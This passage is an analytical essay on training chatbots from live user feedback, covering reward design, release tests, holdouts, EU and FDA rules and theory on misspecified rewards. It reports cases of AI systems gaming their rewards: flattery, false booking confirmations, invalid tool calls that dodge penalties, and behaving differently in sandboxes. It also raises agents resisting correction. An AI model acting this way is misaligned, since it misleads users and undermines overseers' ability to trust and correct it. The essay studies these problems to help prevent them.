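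A chatbot's text can remain in use after the chatbot is withdrawn. People publish its replies online, and researchers collect conversations for training, as when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained newer models on conversations that contained the replies of older GPT models. Suppose 20% of human-written feedback on essays is full of praise, compared with 60% of a flattering chatbot's. If the chatbot wrote a tenth of the feedback in a new training set, a model that imitates the whole set will be full of praise for 24% of essays, even if the chatbot has been withdrawn. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also confirms that GPT-4o remained available to software developers after its retirement from ChatGPT, so it could continue to produce new text.

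A developer can filter out such text if they can identify it, or train on better examples afterwards. The effect is therefore reversible in principle, but other companies may already have copied the text, and each would have to do the same work.

| What changed | What could reverse it | Cost and delay | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Loading a saved version | About a day for ChatGPT in April 2025, plus any real improvements in the withdrawn version | Nothing in the weights |
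| Code with hidden faults | Finding and rewriting it | Programmers' time, often months later | Data already lost or stolen |
| Attachment to a model | Time and an acceptable replacement | About six months between GPT-4o's two removals | Grief, and pressure to copy the old style |
| Publishers' habits | A different ranking, kept in place | Probably years | Audiences and careers built on the old ranking |
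| Text in later training sets | Filtering and retraining | A new training run for each affected model | Copies that nobody has identified |
| A death or permanent injury | Nothing | | The whole loss |

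## Safeguards between user feedback and the next model

Because some of these losses are permanent, the most useful safeguards work before a new model reaches everyone. A developer can change what the reward measures, test each version, release it gradually and monitor effects that the reward leaves out.

Developers can also clean or supplement the training data, with uneven results. Filters miss borderline replies and subtle attacks. Adding safety examples helped little in Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations. But OpenAI researchers improved a model on 44 of 53 tests by devoting a small share of its training to rewarding traits such as truthfulness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*.

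### Limiting the weight of users' reactions

The simplest safeguard is a cap on how much users' reactions count toward the reward. Suppose a chatbot's reward combines a quality score with the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.5 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while an accurate one scores 0.6 and 0.3. If approval makes up 10% of the reward, the accurate reply scores higher, 0.57 to 0.51. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.53 to 0.51.

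Capping the weight on user feedback doesn't help when two replies get the same quality score. If a flattering reply and another reply both score 0.6 for quality, the flattering one wins at any weight above zero. Meta's lower weight on hearts, 0.1, still nearly tripled the chatbot's use of "bye".

A developer can also combine many signals and count some of them as penalties. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, did this for Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as gaining an insight, complaining or returning within a few days. They then tried different weightings on simulated conversations.

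Rewarding only agreement from users increased predicted return visits 95% as much as rewarding a mixture of 26 signals. But users also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that signs of distress fell because users were disclosing less. Rewarding longer messages drew out rumination and distress. Only the 26-signal mixture increased positive emotion and appreciation without significantly changing negative emotion or distress.

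In a live A/B test, the resulting chatbot improved user retention. However, the mixture was safer for choosing among existing replies than as a reward for reinforcement learning, where replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much useful content.

### Asking for a judgement after the outcome

A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's recommendation until the television arrives without the feature they wanted. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore delays the judgement until after the outcome. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something. The software then reveals information about the result, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement, before the simulated customer judges the chatbot.

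Even an imperfect simulated outcome can remove the incentive to mislead. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but it can't influence the simulated outcome of a given purchase if the simulator has no access to the conversation. Errors in the simulator can still train the chatbot to give bad advice, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

Liang and colleagues tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, who made imaginary purchases using answers the chatbots had written in advance.

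| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit to the buyer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

An A/B test that measured only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between these chatbots. But the participants learned one clear fact within minutes, while advice about a quarrel with a sister may have no clear result for months. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such situations need more elaborate simulations. Ratings given in hindsight can also mislead if the chatbot has changed the user's judgment. For example, Bob, the imaginary user whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, approves of the result afterwards.

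A company could instead ask real users weeks later whether the chatbot had helped, but the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose a chatbot helps 700 of 1,000 users and harms the other 300. If 30% of those it helped answer the survey and only 10% of those it harmed do, 88% of the answers will be positive. Zhu and colleagues decided against a standard depression questionnaire because surveys are a burden and people who stop answering can bias the results. They used return visits as their long-term outcome because the software records them automatically, although people can return to a product that harms them.

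### Removing credit for influencing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward a system earns by changing its users. The paper calls a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if its desirable condition is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour.

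In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

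In the earlier example of a sensational feed, scoring every choice by readers' original taste would lower the optimal level of sensationalism from 2 to 1. Readers' taste would still rise to 1.25, but the increase would not add to the system's score.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where it slowed the change in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the change only at first. But even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat, so removing the incentive is safe only if the system's unintended influence is harmless.

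A developer must also estimate how users would have changed without the system. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't generally reveal this for effects that build up over several steps. The method also doesn't address tastes users already have, such as a liking for praise.

### Tests that can block a release

A behavioural evaluation tests each new version of the model on a set of difficult conversations and measures how often the model flatters, deceives or encourages harm. It can catch faults that users like, but it keeps them out of a release only if the developer is willing to block versions that fail.

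The test also has to resemble the situation where the fault appears. Standard sycophancy tests missed the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' chatbots gave to vulnerable users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for harmful social behaviour using real users' questions, but notes that this can't capture patterns that develop over long use. In a follow-up with 90 conversations, a violation in the chatbot's first reply predicted later violations. Short tests can therefore give some warning, but measuring attachment or dependence requires following real people.

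Frequent updates can also let small harms accumulate undetected. Suppose each update raises the rate of inappropriate agreement by 0.1 percentage points, and the test detects only changes of at least one point. Every update passes, but after 100 updates, about three weeks at Cursor's pace, the rate has risen by ten points. *Proactive Service Agents* recommends combining version records with regression tests, which check whether an update has damaged something that used to work. To catch slow drift, the developer should compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

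### Gradual releases and holdout groups

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, checks for problems and then expands the release. This limits the damage from obvious faults, but so small a group produces fewer cases of rare ones. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a 1% stage would have included 5 million people. A fault that seriously harmed one user in a million each week would have harmed about five of them, compared with 500 after a full release, and staff could easily have missed five cases.

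A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older version for months while everyone else receives updates. It can detect effects that build up gradually over many updates and that short A/B tests miss. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) proposes a similar design for models that adapt to individuals, in which researchers follow the same people while one version updates and another stays fixed. Researchers must also separately evaluate how the updated model affects people's choices and outcomes, according to the paper.

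That separate evaluation matters because a company that measures only return visits in the holdout could mistake dependence for success. The company must also keep following people who leave, or the most dissatisfied users will disappear from the comparison. Holdout users also miss real improvements. If the old version gives dangerous medical advice, the company should correct it for them too, even though this complicates the experiment.

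Monitoring is most useful when it covers quantities that aren't part of the reward, such as the editing rate, which showed that Composer was asking too many questions. Ash's users seemed less distressed in some simulations, but there may have been another explanation, judging by the length of their messages. Such a measure is no longer an independent check if the company starts using it to choose between versions.

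### Why an average can hide serious harm

Suppose a company surveys users' well-being on a 100-point scale, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. An update lowers well-being by 10 points for the 2% of users who are vulnerable and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall average falls by only 0.2 points.

For a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed on each version is about

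n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ the difference to detect.

| People compared | Average fall | People needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.2 points | About 157,000 |
| The vulnerable 2%, correctly identified | 10 points | 63, from a sample of about 3,150 users |
| A flagged 2%, of whom half are vulnerable | 5 points | About 250, from a sample of about 12,500 users |

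Looking at the right subgroup reduces the required sample by a factor of 50. Identifying that subgroup imperfectly still reduces it by a factor of about 12.

Averaging over more users doesn't reveal that an update harms a small group if it benefits everyone else. If 2% of users lose 10 points each and the other 98% gain half a point each, the overall average rises by 0.29 points. A larger sample only makes the company more confident that the update is good.

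If a company tests 20 subgroups and the update affects none of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold nearly doubles the number of vulnerable people needed, from 63 to about 120. The company also has to know which users to check, which may require sensitive information about addiction or mental illness.

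*Regimes* (2026) shows the same weakness in an automatic improvement process. The process accepts changes based on overall accuracy, so it could accept one that made the system worse at one type of question if others improved enough. One change raised the number of correct answers to 100 new questions from 74 to 82, and no type of question got worse. Only six questions tested whether the system would admit that it lacked an answer. It passed all six, but a system that failed such questions 20% of the time would still have a 26% chance of passing them all.

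User ratings can also hide differences between groups. Frik and colleagues cite a study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. The average scores hid the preferences of minority groups. Frik and colleagues found no official standards for designing the tools that collect such feedback.

### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. For example, a hiring system that ranks women too low may lead managers to interview fewer women, so the next version has less evidence that the rankings were wrong.

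Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified (Springlex, 2024). *Recital 128* explains the exception for systems that keep learning, which applies if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The rule can require a new assessment after an unplanned change of purpose, but a plan that permits retraining on ratings could still let a system gradually become more flattering unless the plan also limits the resulting behaviour.

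Routine retraining can be a borderline case for reassessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes an employer that periodically retrains a hiring system on the latest year of applications. Each retraining may slightly change how well the system works for different demographic groups. Whether the employer needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one covered such changes.

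A general chatbot retrained on ratings normally falls outside both articles, because the Act classifies most high-risk systems by their intended purpose. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. A company that uses a chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants would have to meet the high-risk rules. It is less clear whether those rules apply when human resources staff use an ordinary chatbot to compare applicants.

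The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment and education. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

One of the amendments could help a chatbot developer test subgroups sooner. The official text on EUR-Lex allows developers of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to find and correct harmful bias, especially when outputs influence later inputs. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet several safeguards. The provision does not require developers to run these checks.

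The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For example, a manufacturer could use images from new hospitals to retrain an AI system that reads scans, as long as the system still met agreed accuracy limits.

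The plan applies only to software that is legally a medical device. A chatbot sold to treat depression could qualify, but a general assistant normally would not, even if users ask it about their seizure medication. Regulators who approve one device may also miss effects on other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital risk model that becomes more accurate after a planned update, while a second system that relies on its scores becomes worse at detecting deteriorating patients.

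### What laboratories have promised

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality problems, block a release. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to describe known limitations when announcing smaller updates. Outsiders can read those announcements and test the released models for sycophancy, but they can't see which versions OpenAI rejected or whether it overruled a warning because of a good A/B result.

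OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, says the company cares more about whether users accomplish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and worked with over 90 physicians on criteria for judging complex conversations. The post also says OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback" but doesn't explain how.

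OpenAI still looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign of usefulness. The flattering April version reportedly did well on the daily measure, so giving less weight to time spent and clicks leaves the most relevant commercial pressure in place.

OpenAI also pays contractors to grade real, anonymised chats for faults including sycophancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The contractors may be less swayed by flattery than the user who received it, but they check facts only for obvious mistakes. ChatGPT's setting that allows training on conversations is on by default for consumers and off for business and educational customers. Anthropic says its human reviewers see only the chats of users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит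 людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. Users can check these settings, but they can't find out how much their conversations influence the next model.

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord. The terms listed in thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* are voluntary commitments, robust internal control, and layers of internal and external review. None of these terms limits training for user approval.

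OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they can examine saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. This could let them check how ratings affected a model, which they could not establish by testing only the public product. But the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

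One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo will investigate whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. A model could pass that investigation and still flatter users because its reward favoured flattery.

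## Whether live training brings back edge instantiation

Safeguards such as release tests and staged rollouts try to give live systems some of the protection that offline training seems to provide automatically. The case for that protection has four premises:

1. While a model trains offline, its attempts affect only recorded or simulated outcomes.
2. People examine the finished model and notice any extreme behaviour before release.
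3. If they notice it, they don't release the model.
4. After release the weights stay fixed, so training can't push the model any further.

If all four are true, an extreme solution costs the developer a failed training run and harms nobody else.

### Where the case for offline training is weak

Isolation usually works, but in 2026 some supposedly isolated training and test runs reached real systems.

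Offline training can also hide the incentive to influence people without removing it, which is why Krueger and colleagues called this protection "potentially brittle". They add that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour. A feed with no incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident, because it has no incentive to preserve them either.

Inspection works only if the model behaves the same during inspection as after release. Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that models that detect a sandbox try tricks there to earn more reward, which would make them look worse than they are in production. But such a model could also look better than it is, if a fault appears only with real users.

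Companies also sometimes release a model despite signs of a fault, as OpenAI did with the flattering ChatGPT model of April 2025.

Once an agent's weights are fixed, the training process stops searching for higher reward, but the agent can still search for ways to reach its goals. *Two notions of a goal* separates learning, which stops at an agent's training cut-off, from choosing actions, which continues after release. The agent in Yudkowsky's cauldron story needs no further training to flood the room. Offline training therefore protects well against a training process that goes to extremes, but much less well against a trained agent that plans.

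Some developers try to learn about users without giving up isolation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes training a recommender on a frozen model of how users respond. The simulator can hold a user's history fixed while the recommender tries several items, which is impossible with a real person. The recommender may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, but the developer can check for this before any real user sees the result.

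### A search that runs through real people

Continual training gives up both the isolation and the fixed weights, so the search for higher reward depends on how real people react and which version the company chooses to release. Yudkowsky argued that one optimizing stage can be enough to produce an extreme result. He was writing about a single agent, but his point also applies to this loop of training and release. Even if the model never plans beyond its next reply, the loop can select for effects on people that take months to develop.

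In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that future AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Experts usually rate an agent's advice before anyone has seen whether it works. Silver and Sutton think this prevents the agent from discovering strategies that experts don't yet appreciate. They propose rewards based on results instead, such as exam scores for a tutor, or heart rate, sleep and activity levels for a health assistant.

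But the experts' judgement also protects against edge instantiation. A rater who read a plan to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces would reject it, even though the plan would score highly under a reward that counted smiles.

Silver and Sutton recognise that a system pursuing a single fixed signal doesn't seem reliably steerable. They sketch an approach in which a neural network chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction adjusts that network over time to "identify and correct any misalignment". They say only that this approach may work. A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, denies that making such agents safe is a straightforward problem with a known solution, which is a stronger claim than Silver and Sutton make. However, their design makes user satisfaction the top-level goal, and satisfied users are poor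 at detecting flattery.

### What happens to qualities that the reward omits

A search over real outcomes is dangerous only if the best-scoring outcomes are bad. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this happens. In its model, people value several quantities, but resources are too limited to increase all of them indefinitely. The reward counts only some of these quantities.

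They prove that if a system maximizing this reward settles in a final state, every quantity the reward omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could take a little from an omitted quantity, give it to one the reward includes and score higher, so it would not have settled.

Suppose an assistant divides ten units of effort between being agreeable (*a*) and protecting the user's welfare (*w*). The true value of the result is √a + √w, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The reward depends only on *a*.

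| Agreeableness (a) | Welfare (w) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

An assistant that starts too blunt, at 2/8, improves at first as training makes it more agreeable. Moving from 5/5 to 6/4 lowers the true value by only 0.02, which a company could easily miss. Moving from 9/1 to 10/0 lowers it by 0.84, about 37 times as much. The reward rises steadily throughout, but training on it can help or do serious damage depending on how strongly training optimizes it.

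Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four valued qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so true value is highest at 5 units of each, or 20 in total. If the reward is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and the other two fall to zero, the system ends with about 7.1 units of each rewarded quality, or 14.1 in total. In their calculations, true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two qualities the reward included.

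They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions, including that an omitted quantity can fall far enough. In the assistant example it can't, because *w* can't go below zero and the true value can't go below 3.16. Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that such lower limits may prevent harm altogether. In one of his examples, maximizing the proxy raises the true value from 4 to about 4.25, because the omitted quantity can't fall any further.

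Neth proposes a condition under which maximizing the reward must end in a worse state than today's, even if losses are limited. The condition holds if a quantity the reward omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that quantity at its minimum is worse than today's. An assistant that starts at 5/5 meets this condition, because the starting point is worth 4.47 and the best result without any protection of welfare is worth 3.16. Neth acknowledges that this describes only the long run and doesn't show how quickly the harm arrives.

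### Whether training produces a model that seeks reward

A real training run may never get close to the highest-scoring outcome. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward for its own sake. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. He thinks training is unlikely to produce such an agent, because a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action.

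In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. The robot may later work out that the button drives its training, but nothing has strengthened a tendency to press it.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce models that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching its goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

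Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the best policy for its reward. Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, since an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. One is REINFORCE, which YouTube adapted for its recommender. Cursor trains Tab in a similar way. Turner had not yet analysed how pre-training a language model would affect his argument, which is an important gap because the model may have read a great deal about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's opposing argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

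Turner's argument about what models want is plausible, but much of the worry about live training doesn't depend on it. Composer made invalid tool calls because those calls avoided a penalty, and Meta's chatbot said goodbye more often because farewells earned hearts. Neither model had to want reward for its own sake to behave this way. In the assistant example, ordinary reinforcement moves the model toward 10/0 as long as more agreeable replies score higher.

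The argument is stronger against sudden jumps to strange extremes, because live feedback mostly reinforces things the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a bizarre reply would earn a huge reward but has a one-in-ten-billion chance of appearing. A chatbot that sends 100 million replies a day would produce it about once every 100 days, and one example among ten billion would probably change the model little.

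At 100 million replies a day, a reply with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about 100 times a day, so live use can uncover behaviour that a small sandbox run would miss. But a model is more likely to reach an extreme through a series of small, rewarded steps than through one rare reply. For example, an assistant that praises users slightly more after each update can eventually praise everything.

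### Whether feedback corrects errors faster than it creates them

Small steps give developers time to correct mistakes, and some researchers expect frequent feedback to make live training safer. Jackson and colleagues argue that each exploit acts as a bug report, and that raising the reward improves the model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Under that condition, frequent updates help, as they do in Christiano's low-stakes argument.

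Adding a second kind of feedback can bring the reward closer to that condition by including a quality the reward had omitted. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on purchases improved an agent's recommendations, while training on requests made during the conversation helped it address shoppers' concerns. The two were complementary, and the agent did better when it learned from purchases first. But neither signal measures whether the shopper could afford the purchase.

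Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this third position. In their model, a person reviews the state of the world at regular intervals and chooses a new reward that counts whatever would then add most to true value. Each round improves true value, provided the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between reviews. If it can waste resources without limit, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

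In the assistant example, a small increase in agreeableness at 2/8 adds twice as much true value as the same increase in welfare, so the reward should count agreeableness. At 5/5 the two increases add the same amount, and the person should stop the training. Suppose one review comes just before 5/5. If the assistant moves half a unit before the next review, it ends near 5.5/4.5, and the true value is less than 0.01 below its peak. If it moves four units, it ends near 9/1, and the true value is 0.47 below its peak.

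However, the person in this proof revises the reward, while Cursor's five-hour cycle updates only the model, and the reward stays the same until staff change it. If the reward is wrong and nobody revises it, frequent updates only optimize it faster. The person must also be able to see *w*, which clicks and ratings may not record. The proof therefore supports frequent feedback only when someone also checks what the reward omits.

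### How far the documented cases went

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest rewarded recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots. Weekly active users rose by 0.1%, but when Pinterest measured for longer and looked separately at people outside its core group of users, it found that their retention and engagement were falling. It then set time thresholds of one second for core users and half a second for the others. In a month-long experiment, total time spent rose by 0.35% and unsuccessful sessions fell by 0.40%.

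The table compares this case with earlier ones. It leaves out Tay because Microsoft never published how that chatbot learned or whether it had a reward.

| Case | Reward | What else changed | How far | Who noticed, and when | Did a patch displace the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, 2018 | Points for reactions, comments and reshares | Angry and false content | One Polish party estimated that its negative posts rose from 50% to 80% | Users in surveys that summer, and internal researchers | Unknown; Facebook changed the ranking of civic and health posts in 2020 |
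| Pinterest's home feed | Downloads and screenshots | Retention of non-core users | A downward trend | Pinterest, through longer measurement | No sign of it; the revised version improved engagement and retention |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Users' ratings, among other signals | Flattery | No published figure, but users noticed it | Some testers before release, and the public within days | Unknown; OpenAI restored an earlier version |
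| Meta AI, larger heart weight | Predicted hearts, with helpfulness and safety | Unneeded goodbyes | "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72% | Meta's researchers, when they studied the trained versions | Not tested |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' responses, including kept edits | Invalid tool calls and unneeded questions | The editing rate fell steeply | Staff, who were monitoring the editing rate | Unclear; both exploits avoided penalties |
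| Simulated booking assistant | Approval from simulated users | Honesty about failed bookings | False confirmations within a few rounds | The researchers, during the experiment | Yes; after filtering, the model talked users out of booking |

The systematic direction that Yudkowsky describes does appear in live systems. Most of the reported changes made a rewarded reaction more likely or a penalty less likely. But a change without a clear direction would be harder to notice, and so less likely to be reported.

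There is less evidence that patching one bad behaviour leads to another. The only clear example is the simulated booking assistant. Composer's two exploits could fit the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether fixing one led to the other. Pinterest's revised thresholds apparently worked, though a month may be too short for a replacement problem to appear.

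None of the products reached an unlimited extreme. Composer's clarifying questions came closest to having no natural stopping point, but staff changed the reward before the assistant got to the point of avoiding every risky edit. Other companies combined user feedback with additional rewards or withdrew the model, so the cases don't show that maximizing the rewards would have been safe.

The product cases fit Yudkowsky's warning that weak systems show mild problems that seem easy to patch, but they equally fit the view that the problem is ordinary and manageable. A better test would be to train models of different abilities on the same reward. If more capable models drifted further or found new exploits after each patch, that would support Yudkowsky's warning. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, larger models were less harmful in one setting and more harmful in two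 others.

### Longer horizons, tools and faster updates

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years and accept short-term losses for long-term gains. Longer horizons discourage clickbait but can reward influence over users. They also make an agent's decisions harder to review. Suppose a health assistant advises someone to give up evenings with friends to get more sleep. After a month, a reviewer might see that the person is lonelier but couldn't yet tell whether the advice would help in the long run. If the reward counts only sleep, heart rate and exercise, the assistant would have no reason to restore the person's social life later.

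Real-world tools let an agent cause greater losses in whatever the reward omits. A chatbot's bad restaurant recommendation can waste the price of a meal, but an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Neth's point that lower limits can prevent large losses would then be less reassuring. An agent with tools might also interfere with attempts to correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that their interactive solution works only if the system doesn't make it harder for people to change its reward.

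Faster updates are dangerous if checks on omitted qualities don't keep up. Suppose agreeableness and welfare both start at 5 units, and each update moves 0.05 units from welfare to agreeableness. With an update every five hours, welfare falls to 4 in about four days and to zero in about three weeks. A weekly check of welfare would catch the shift when agreeableness was near 6.7 and welfare near 3.3, with a true value of 4.41. A quarterly check would come long after welfare had reached zero. But if the company makes each update smaller, so that the total change per week stays the same, a shorter cycle does no extra harm and gives staff more chances to intervene.

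Yudkowsky lists three main ways to avoid edge instantiation in powerful agents: give the agent a goal that covers everything people value, limit how strongly it optimizes, or make it avoid large effects on anything important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that increasing a suitable reward would produce real improvement if every quantity omitted from the reward were held constant. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the omitted quantities are numerous and unknown.

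*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several earlier works on limiting optimization power. Yudkowsky considers this an open problem for advanced agents, but it is more practical for current chatbots, since the developer can cap how far a model changes before someone checks what the reward omits. The cap should also cover changes that come from a company choosing between versions with A/B tests.
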